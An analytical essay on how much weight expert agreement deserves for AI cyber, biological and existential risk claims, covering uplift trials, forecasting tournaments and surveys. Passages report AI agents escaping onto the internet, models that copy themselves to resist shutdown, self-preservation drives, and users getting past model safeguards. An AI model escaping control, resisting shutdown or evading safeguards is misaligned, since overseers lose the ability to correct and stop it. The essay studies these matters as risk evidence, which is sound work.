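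A hundred signatures on one letter are also not a hundred separate assessments. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, for instance, were founding partners of Project Glasswing, so readers had already heard from them in April. The letter addresses governments, but most of its signatories come from a single sector.

The warning would have been more useful with a number. "Far more widespread" could mean twice as many attacks or fifty times as many, so nobody will be able to say next year whether the signatories were right. Cheng and colleagues were more specific in May, when they predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. That window opened on 22 November 2026 and closes in May 2027.

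### The September pushback

Security specialists objected more loudly in September, after several labs' AI agents had broken out onto the internet and Dario Amodei had warned of a swarm that could take it over. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, collected their objections. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's was "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how such a botnet would work, survive or escape the police.

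Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, said that humans couldn't unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that such models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. This is a strong objection to the idea of a model living on hijacked laptops, but a weaker one to the idea of a swarm that stays in its data centre and controls the laptops from there. In that case, though, the owner of the data centre can switch it off.

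Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said the incidents were worth taking seriously but objected to using them as an argument for AI doom. Matt Hartman, a former US cyber official now at Merlin Group, said companies could manage harmful agents by monitoring them and limiting their permissions. Someone could agree with both men and still accept the April claim about Mythos and every number in the institute's evaluation, so it would be a mistake to quote them as evidence that experts had changed their minds about Mythos.

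It is hard to tell whether these two security executives were speaking against their own interests. They played down the threat, but they also recommended established security controls, which are the kind of thing security companies sell.

### Incidents and losses since April

Attackers have begun to use AI as the warnings described. On 11 May Google announced what it called the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Axios mentions an attack on US water systems that used a script apparently written by AI. These cases don't show that the attackers needed a model as good as Mythos, and there are too few of them to show how common such attacks are.

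The labs' own runaway agents show that recent models can break into real systems, which the institute's simulations could not show. But no criminal was directing them, so they provide little evidence of what criminals will do.

Loss figures are not yet much help in judging these claims. In its April announcement, Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year worldwide, but said the number was hard to estimate. If AI added $10 billion, the total would rise by 2%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. The FBI's count of reported losses is more precise, but the 2026 count can't be complete until the year ends, and it will include every sort of online crime, most of it unrelated to software flaws.

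The absence of a visible catastrophe is only weak evidence against Anthropic's warning. The warning depended on such abilities reaching people who would misuse them, and Anthropic limited who could use Mythos for months. Even in October, when it widened access to its most capable models for cyber work, security professionals had to apply and qualify. Wiblin adds that some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, and that criminals are slow to change their habits. The claim of severe fallout remains unproven, and it can be tested more fairly once equally capable models are available to anyone.

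### The cryptography disclosures of December

The newest claim goes beyond flaws in particular programs. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those running the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

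Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed they were the source. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing, and their statement contains no hashes that would let anyone check the findings later.

Two labs and the US government now agree, but the government learned of the weaknesses from the labs, so there were at most two separate discoveries. The labs say they worked separately, and if so their findings support each other. The NSA's agreement is also evidence, because its expert cryptographers could have found a mistake in the mathematics. Outsiders can also watch whether the companies act on their claims. They say they are moving their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and they probably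 wouldn't take on that much work if they didn't believe the weaknesses were real.

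## Worked case: the biological risk claims

A company can find out whether a model can break into software by letting it try. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a biological weapon, so researchers test the parts that are safe to test and experts estimate the rest. Claims about biological risk therefore rely more on expert opinion than claims about cyber risk do.

The claim is that AI models make it easier for people to cause harm with biological agents. Knowledge tests measure which questions a model can answer, uplift trials measure whether people achieve more with a model than without one, and case reports show what people have tried to do. Commentators often quote one kind of result as though it were another.

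### What each sector has claimed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, but its policy required them unless the company could show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic also wrote that it was preparing for later models, which it thought more likely to cross that threshold.

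OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability. The rating is meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do so and called the rating a precaution. It later said the same about GPT-5. Yet Fortune (2025) told its readers that the agent's rating meant it could give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI had not ruled out but had not found either.

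A precautionary rating is weak evidence of danger because a lab may also give one to a harmless model. Suppose a lab would tighten its safeguards 95% of the time for a model that could help a novice and 60% of the time for one that couldn't. A decision to tighten them then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If two labs decided independently, the combined ratio would be about 2.5, but the labs watch each other closely, so it is probably lower.

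Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold. This may not conflict with the other two labs' judgments, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows that the thresholds are worded differently. Google's requires enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI require only significant help for people with some technical training who want a known weapon. The wording of Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, is also a problem, because the company has said that, taken "at face value", it would mean Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help.

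Governments have mostly warned about what could happen. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, said in October that AI could change the threat. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models answering biology questions better than before but still struggling to complete a full design task. The International AI Safety Report 2026 noted that several companies had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. On that point, the report repeats the companies' own uncertainty. The US National Academies' 2025 report on AI in the life sciences dealt mainly with specialised design tools, not chatbots, and judged that the tools then available could not design a new virus.

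In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity nonprofit NTI praises OpenAI for choosing the "High" rating without definitive evidence. That is agreement about policy, so counting NTI as a second organisation that had found the model dangerous would be a mistake.

The sceptics don't share one position either. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought people overstated the risks of open-weight models and that the real danger was regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was releasing open models at the time, so his view matched his employer's interest. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists accepted that a model tuned for biology might be riskier than a general chatbot but told Semafor that the physical work would remain very difficult. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), says that a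 fair number of scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient, a view that is compatible with every test result in this field.

### What the knowledge tests measure

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. Its questions cover practical troubleshooting of laboratory work and exclude explicitly hazardous material. A leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialties, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

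The experts' scores look surprisingly low. The full test has 279 questions, of which 107 don't need images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' accuracy on those 107 as 21.1%. Part of the reason is the format. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, will get

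**0.75⁵ ≈ 24%**

of the questions right. Someone who is right 85% of the time will get 44%. A model can therefore score almost twice as high as an expert while having a fairly small advantage on each statement.

The result is still strong evidence for the first step of the claim, capability, because it shows that models can answer hard practical virology questions that most specialists get wrong. It doesn't show that a novice would know which question to ask, recognise a bad answer or manage the physical work.

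### The early studies of uplift

The first controlled studies mostly asked people to write plans or answer questions, with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them, though not OpenAI's:

| Study | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
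| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Questions on several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |

The RAND and OpenAI studies were too small to prove that chatbots were no more dangerous than a search engine, though many people took them as proof. Even if RAND had divided its 15 teams as evenly as possible, the two groups' averages would have had to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect, to be statistically significant. Some of RAND's teams also ran into models that refused to answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) more accurately describes these studies as limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. The studies also tested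 models from around 2023, so they are a poor basis for judging the models of late 2026.

In Anthropic's later trials, by contrast, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues say that results like these contributed to Anthropic's decision on safeguards. But the comparison gives only the ratios, without a significance test, and such trials had often involved only eight to ten people.

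### The trial on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, giving them eight sets of tasks that required only a computer. Participants could use either several leading models or the internet without any models, and some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. They were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

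That interval is far from 1, so the uplift on these tasks was almost certainly real. The participants also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the participants had ample time. Only ten people without a science background took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions, so the comparison with experts rests on many answers from a very small group.

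Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, apparently because the novices ignored good advice or asked for it badly. This can be read as reassuring, since people don't automatically perform well when given a strong model, but the uplift could also grow as people learn to use the models. The safeguards were a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

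### The laboratory trial

The most important evidence comes from a trial that put novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals can't explain the results.

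The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Those figures alone are weak evidence about whether models help. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a significant difference on the trial's one-sided test. That is a rate of 17%, about two and a half times the internet group's. If a model had raised novices' chances by half, the trial would probably not have found a significant difference.

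Other results favoured the models slightly. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with a small harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. It makes a fourfold gain like the one on computer tasks very unlikely for mid-2025 models in a laboratory.

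Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Some commentators concluded that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that no text can supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author, 2026) tested that explanation using the participants' transcripts and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right materials before any physical work, and a model should be able to help with that choice. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had requested several items, including wrong ones. According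 to their notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right approach in their last attempt.

The success rate for the physical part was therefore up to 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If everyone who requested materials had received good advice and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

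Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back and cope better with badly written questions. Their analysis weakens the argument that physical skill will always protect us. It does not show that a trial with current models would find a large effect, since a novice would still have to get through the other tasks. The models have improved at the design work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents outperformed the median expert on several design and automation tasks.

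### What forecasters made of the evidence

None of these trials measures the chance of an attack. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit behind LEAP, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

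Most participants didn't expect AI to match that team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Most participants had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, erring toward too little concern.

One forecast in the study is a reason not to combine the two results and conclude that experts now put the yearly risk at 1.5%. The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live and dangerous virus, and their median estimate for that world was 1.25%. So they appeared slightly more worried by an AI that passes a written test than by one that had actually given that many people the ability. The difference between the medians may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of faster AI progress in general. In either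 case, the fivefold rise is a poor estimate of how much danger the test result adds.

A later survey gives another reason. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study of the laboratory trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question after o3 had passed the test. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, if experts really thought that such a result multiplied the risk by five, one would expect a higher median.

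These forecasters were also wrong about the laboratory trial, but this time they were too concerned. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists overestimated the novices most, forecasting 30% and 40%, but those figures imply that models would raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard their work is for a beginner more than how much models would help.

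Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That was a sensible response, because the trial tested one step of the claim with models that were already going out of date. The forecasters put the risk at only 0.7% even if a future trial found that models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. They evidently believed that much of the risk depends on other things, such as whether anyone wants to carry out an attack.

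The median also doesn't show how much these people disagreed at first. A quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or below, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or above. The range narrowed considerably in the repeat survey, but by then everyone had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts, so the survey itself partly caused the later agreement.

### Actual attempts

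Investigators have not publicly linked any mass-casualty biological attack to an AI model. The closest evidence is a report Anthropic published in September 2026 about five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the cases and what outside experts thought of them. Some of the scientists had military or state connections, and some used false accounts or intermediaries to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

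Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell what relationship, if any, the work had to a state weapons programme. Hiding one's identity could be a sign of secret weapons work, but a scientist in a blocked country who wants the best tool would do the same. Over 30 days, Anthropic's wider search found about 35 biological projects connected with what it called adversarial state institutions, and it said most were ordinary civilian science.

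Everyone in this debate accepts that the same knowledge can be used to heal or harm, but they draw different conclusions. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) warned that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Koblentz used the same fact to explain why research on a dangerous disease is not suspicious in itself.

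The users in the five cases were trained scientists, whereas the labs' lower thresholds and both large studies concern novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most. If models mainly help people who are already competent, a trial with undergraduates could find no effect even as the danger grew. A larger version of the laboratory trial, with participants who have some training, would test that possibility better than another survey.

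### Following the citations back

In 2023 an anonymous blogger known as 1a3orn examined the evidence cited for the biological risk of open models. The essay, *Propaganda or Science*, starts from a policy paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI and follows every relevant citation in it. AI researchers shared the essay widely enough for Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* to mention it.

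1a3orn proposed two conditions that good evidence should meet. The model must supply information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lacking it must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If access to materials is 99.9% of the difficulty, a perfect tutor removes only the other 0.1%.

Most of the citations traced back to one of two sources. The first was an experiment in which students without graduate training in science used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic. The policy paper cited it directly, along with an overview and a conference statement that both cited it. The Center for AI Safety also relied on it. But the experiment had no control group. The students would have found worrying information with a chatbot whether or not a search engine would have worked just as well, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that chatbots add to the danger, even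 when four documents repeat it.

The second source was Anthropic, which said that more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts had shown that models without safeguards could speed up misuse. Dario Amodei told Congress much the same. Neither statement came with data, and both rested on the same work. 1a3orn accepted that the statements were some evidence, but thought them far too little to justify a law.

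Some of the criticism went too far. Readers pointed out that the policy paper did not call for a ban on existing open models and said in a footnote that it did not claim they were already too risky. A researcher on a follow-up experiment replied that the experiment had no control group and so could not show that current models increased the risk for non-experts, but defended the concern about future models. 1a3orn had shown that the citations were weak evidence, not that the claim was false.

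Later trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues fixed the worst fault by including a control group, which let them test whether models add anything to the internet. 1a3orn had also complained that nothing in the chain of citations, apart from Anthropic's private data, could have shown that open models were fine. The laboratory trial could have produced a reassuring result about models in general, and it largely did. Its main result fell short of the large effect some experts had expected, and the researchers published it anyway.

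The second condition is only partly met. The reanalysis suggests that bad information was a real obstacle in one laboratory task, but no study shows how much of the difficulty of an entire attack comes from a lack of information. In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. Two years later, novices using the best available models mostly failed at a simplified version of the work. Nobody has published an equally good test of the models that existed at three years.

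### A small group of experts

1a3orn also noticed that Open Philanthropy, which later helped to fund LEAP, had funded much of the chain. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. 1a3orn suspected that the foundation might be paying for conclusions it already wanted. The evidence for this is thin, because a funder that worries about a danger will support people who study it. The foundation had also funded the institute that housed the researcher who wrote a paper 1a3orn cited for the opposite view. Even so, the shared funding is a reason not to treat these groups' agreement as independent.

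The later and better studies also come from a small community. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) wrote the full version of the epidemic forecasting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Luca Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial and wrote *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report on how to turn test results into estimates of risk. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio worked on the forecasting study and the trial on computer tasks. SecureBio also helped compare o3 with the virologists. Jon Sanders worked on the forecasting study and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial.

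Because of these overlaps, a forecast, a trial and a risk estimate that look like the work of three organisations may all depend on the same person's idea of how an attack would happen. That doesn't make the results wrong. Few people have the skills for this research, so some overlap is likely. The same group of people also produced both the most alarming result and the most reassuring one, which would be odd if they were only defending a position.

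### How this compares with cyber risk

Secrecy is a more lasting problem in biology than in software security. Anthropic could publish hashes of its reports on software flaws because it expected to release the reports once the flaws were fixed. Nobody can patch the human body, so a dangerous biological finding may never become safe to publish. Specialists may have good evidence that they can't show, but people convinced by a bad argument can also claim that their evidence is too dangerous to share. The best substitute for publishing the evidence is to let a few reviewers with different employers, including a known sceptic, examine it and publish only their verdict.

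Waiting for incidents won't settle the matter either. Attackers break into computers every day, so a large change in their methods should eventually become visible, but human-caused epidemics are rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% and another thinks AI has raised it to 1.5%. The probability of ten years without one is 97% if the first expert is right and 86% if the second is, a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 in favour of the first. It would take about 90 years without one to reach a ratio of 3.

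The weight that agreement deserves therefore depends on the step of the claim. It adds almost nothing on capability, because anyone can look at the test scores, and the experts who predicted them were off by years. On uplift, the laboratory trial should count for more than any number of signatures, at least for the models it tested. Informed opinion deserves more weight for the models of late 2026, because Rodriguez and colleagues have given specific reasons to expect better results and no published trial has yet checked them.

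The evidence on whether anyone will use a model this way, and on how many people would die, is mostly expert opinion. The experts share funders, colleagues and published studies, so their errors are probably closely correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, four endorsements with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of only about 3.6. Asking more biosecurity researchers would add less than asking people with different evidence, such as investigators of past attacks, technicians who teach beginners in a laboratory, and developers who have tested their own open models.

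A ratio of 3.6 can still matter when the harm is so large. If AI raised the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Even with only a 10% chance that the increase is real, that is at least 120 expected deaths a year. The experts also thought that precautions would reduce the risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. A person can support those measures without believing that a chatbot has ever made a novice capable of serious harm.

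## When the sectors disagree, and which groups have forecast AI best

People in every sector accept that AI poses cyber and biological dangers worth testing for. They disagree much more about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or whether it could wipe out humanity. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Experts can fail to agree on a true claim for several reasons, so their disagreement doesn't prove that these warnings are hype.

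### What a missing endorsement shows

A sector that doesn't endorse a claim may have examined and rejected it, or may never have been able to examine it. Suppose again that a sector endorses a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.2. If the sector examined the claim and didn't endorse it, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which would lower the claim's probability from 50% to 33%. But people who can't see the evidence will stay silent whether or not the claim is true, so their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A canvass should therefore record "no", "don't know" and "haven't seen the evidence" as different answers.

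AI companies often see the evidence first. Before Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, a survey of academics and officials would probably have found nobody who knew about them.

Surveys also add a delay. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one of the best-known attempts to quantify these risks, collected its forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The organisers released the results in July 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and Saeri and colleagues were still citing the tournament's extinction estimate in 2026.

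### Two ways to be wrong

Someone judging a warning can believe a false alarm or dismiss a true warning. Insisting on more agreement makes the first error rarer and the second more common. This table uses the same probabilities as before and assumes that the four sectors judge independently:

| Sectors that must endorse a claim | False claims believed | True claims dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 59% | 3% |
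| At least two | 18% | 18% |
| At least three | 3% | 52% |
| All four | 0.2% | 87% |

A person who waits for all four sectors to agree will almost never believe a false alarm, but will dismiss 87% of true warnings. Disagreement among experts is therefore a poor reason to call a claim hype, because on these numbers they seldom all agree, even on true warnings.

The best rule depends on how harmful it is to dismiss a true warning compared with believing a false one. If a fifth of all claims are true and the two errors are equally harmful, requiring three sectors to agree does best on average. If dismissing a true warning is ten times as harmful, two sectors are enough, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, one is enough. Dismissing a true warning of extinction would be even worse, but that is a better reason to take cheap precautions than to believe the claim, since anyone can raise the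 stakes of a warning by describing a worse disaster.

The sectors also need to be independent. If all four repeat one source, requiring more of them to agree changes nothing, and every row of the table would show 20% and 40%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament tested whether discussion could bring people closer together on these risks. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other dangers, and 89 were superforecasters. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and could predict what the others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the main results:

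| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | About 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. After four months of discussion, few people had changed their minds.

The gap is between specialists and generalists, so it doesn't show how much companies, universities and governments differ. Recruitment explains some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter also suggests that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

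The format may explain why so few people changed their views. Participants wrote in the comments that they had to read one another's hasty notes and wait a week or more for replies. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that people weighing weak evidence about the distant future should have learned something from one another, unless they were looking for confirmation of their own views. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they might soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

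That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it far surpasses people would expect little harm at first and a great deal later. In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of risk. This may not mean much, since it is easier to guess the majority view if you share it.

The size of the estimates also depends on how the organisers word the question. When they asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. One of the institute's staff thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but a figure like 0.38% could still be far off.

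### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, with nine superforecasters and two experts on the sceptical side and 11 experts on the concerned side. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. The organisers picked the two sides because they disagreed, so the gap between them is much larger than the usual gap between sectors.

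Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small movement had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

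Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked them to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, the organisation that studied the Hugging Face attack, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned side would worry less if it didn't. But the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

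Another informative crux was whether others on their own side would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind usually means something has happened. But it also means that opinions within each side depend on one another, so ten people who change their minds together may be reacting to one person's judgement.

The two sides were much closer on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people on most economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned side 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halved population and very low wellbeing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Much of their dispute about this century is therefore about timing.

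### What Field's survey adds

The adversarial collaboration compared two extreme groups, but Field found a similar division in his broader survey of AI experts. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. An expert's answer to one of these questions was a good clue to their answers to the others.

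Where these experts worked explained less about their views than one might expect. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5 compared with 3.27, but only about 14 people from industry took part. Only the safety researchers differed greatly from the other groups. If the industry simply wanted people to believe warnings of catastrophe, it had apparently not persuaded its own ordinary engineers and researchers.

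The individual statements show where the disagreement lies:

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but differed much more on whether people could stop it. There were few safety researchers, but that second gap is too wide to be easily explained by chance.

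Field expected unfamiliarity with safety research to explain much of the scepticism. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against this as a full explanation, because its sceptics spent 80 hours studying the subject and finished almost as sceptical as they began.

### Evidence, priors, definitions and values

Some of these disputes are about evidence. People can test whether an AI system can copy itself and resist shutdown, and the sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations than to theory. OpenAI's escaped agents are at least a partial demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

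Much of the remaining disagreement comes from priors, the beliefs people held before looking at the evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned side started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and trusted long chains of theoretical argument more than the sceptics did. In the tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Facts about AI can't explain that pattern, which hints that priors played a part there too.

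Bayes' rule explains why such people can look at the same evidence and seem to move further apart. If a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned expert at 20% both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the sceptic rises to 1.2% and the expert to 71%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Bringing the sceptic up to even 20% would require evidence with a ratio of about 208.

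Differing definitions account for another part of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes many outcomes that most people would call disastrous. One reader of their summary wrote that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome. Two people who share that view could give answers that differ by a factor of five if one is thinking of extinction and the other of any extremely bad outcome.

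People can also disagree about the odds and still agree about what is worth doing, or the reverse. One of the sceptics thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, so counting the 43% as opponents of safety research would misrepresent many of them.

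### The tournament's first results

More argument about priors is unlikely to settle much, so it makes sense to ask which groups have been right about the things we can already check. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. On four tests of AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to the result that occurred:

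| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

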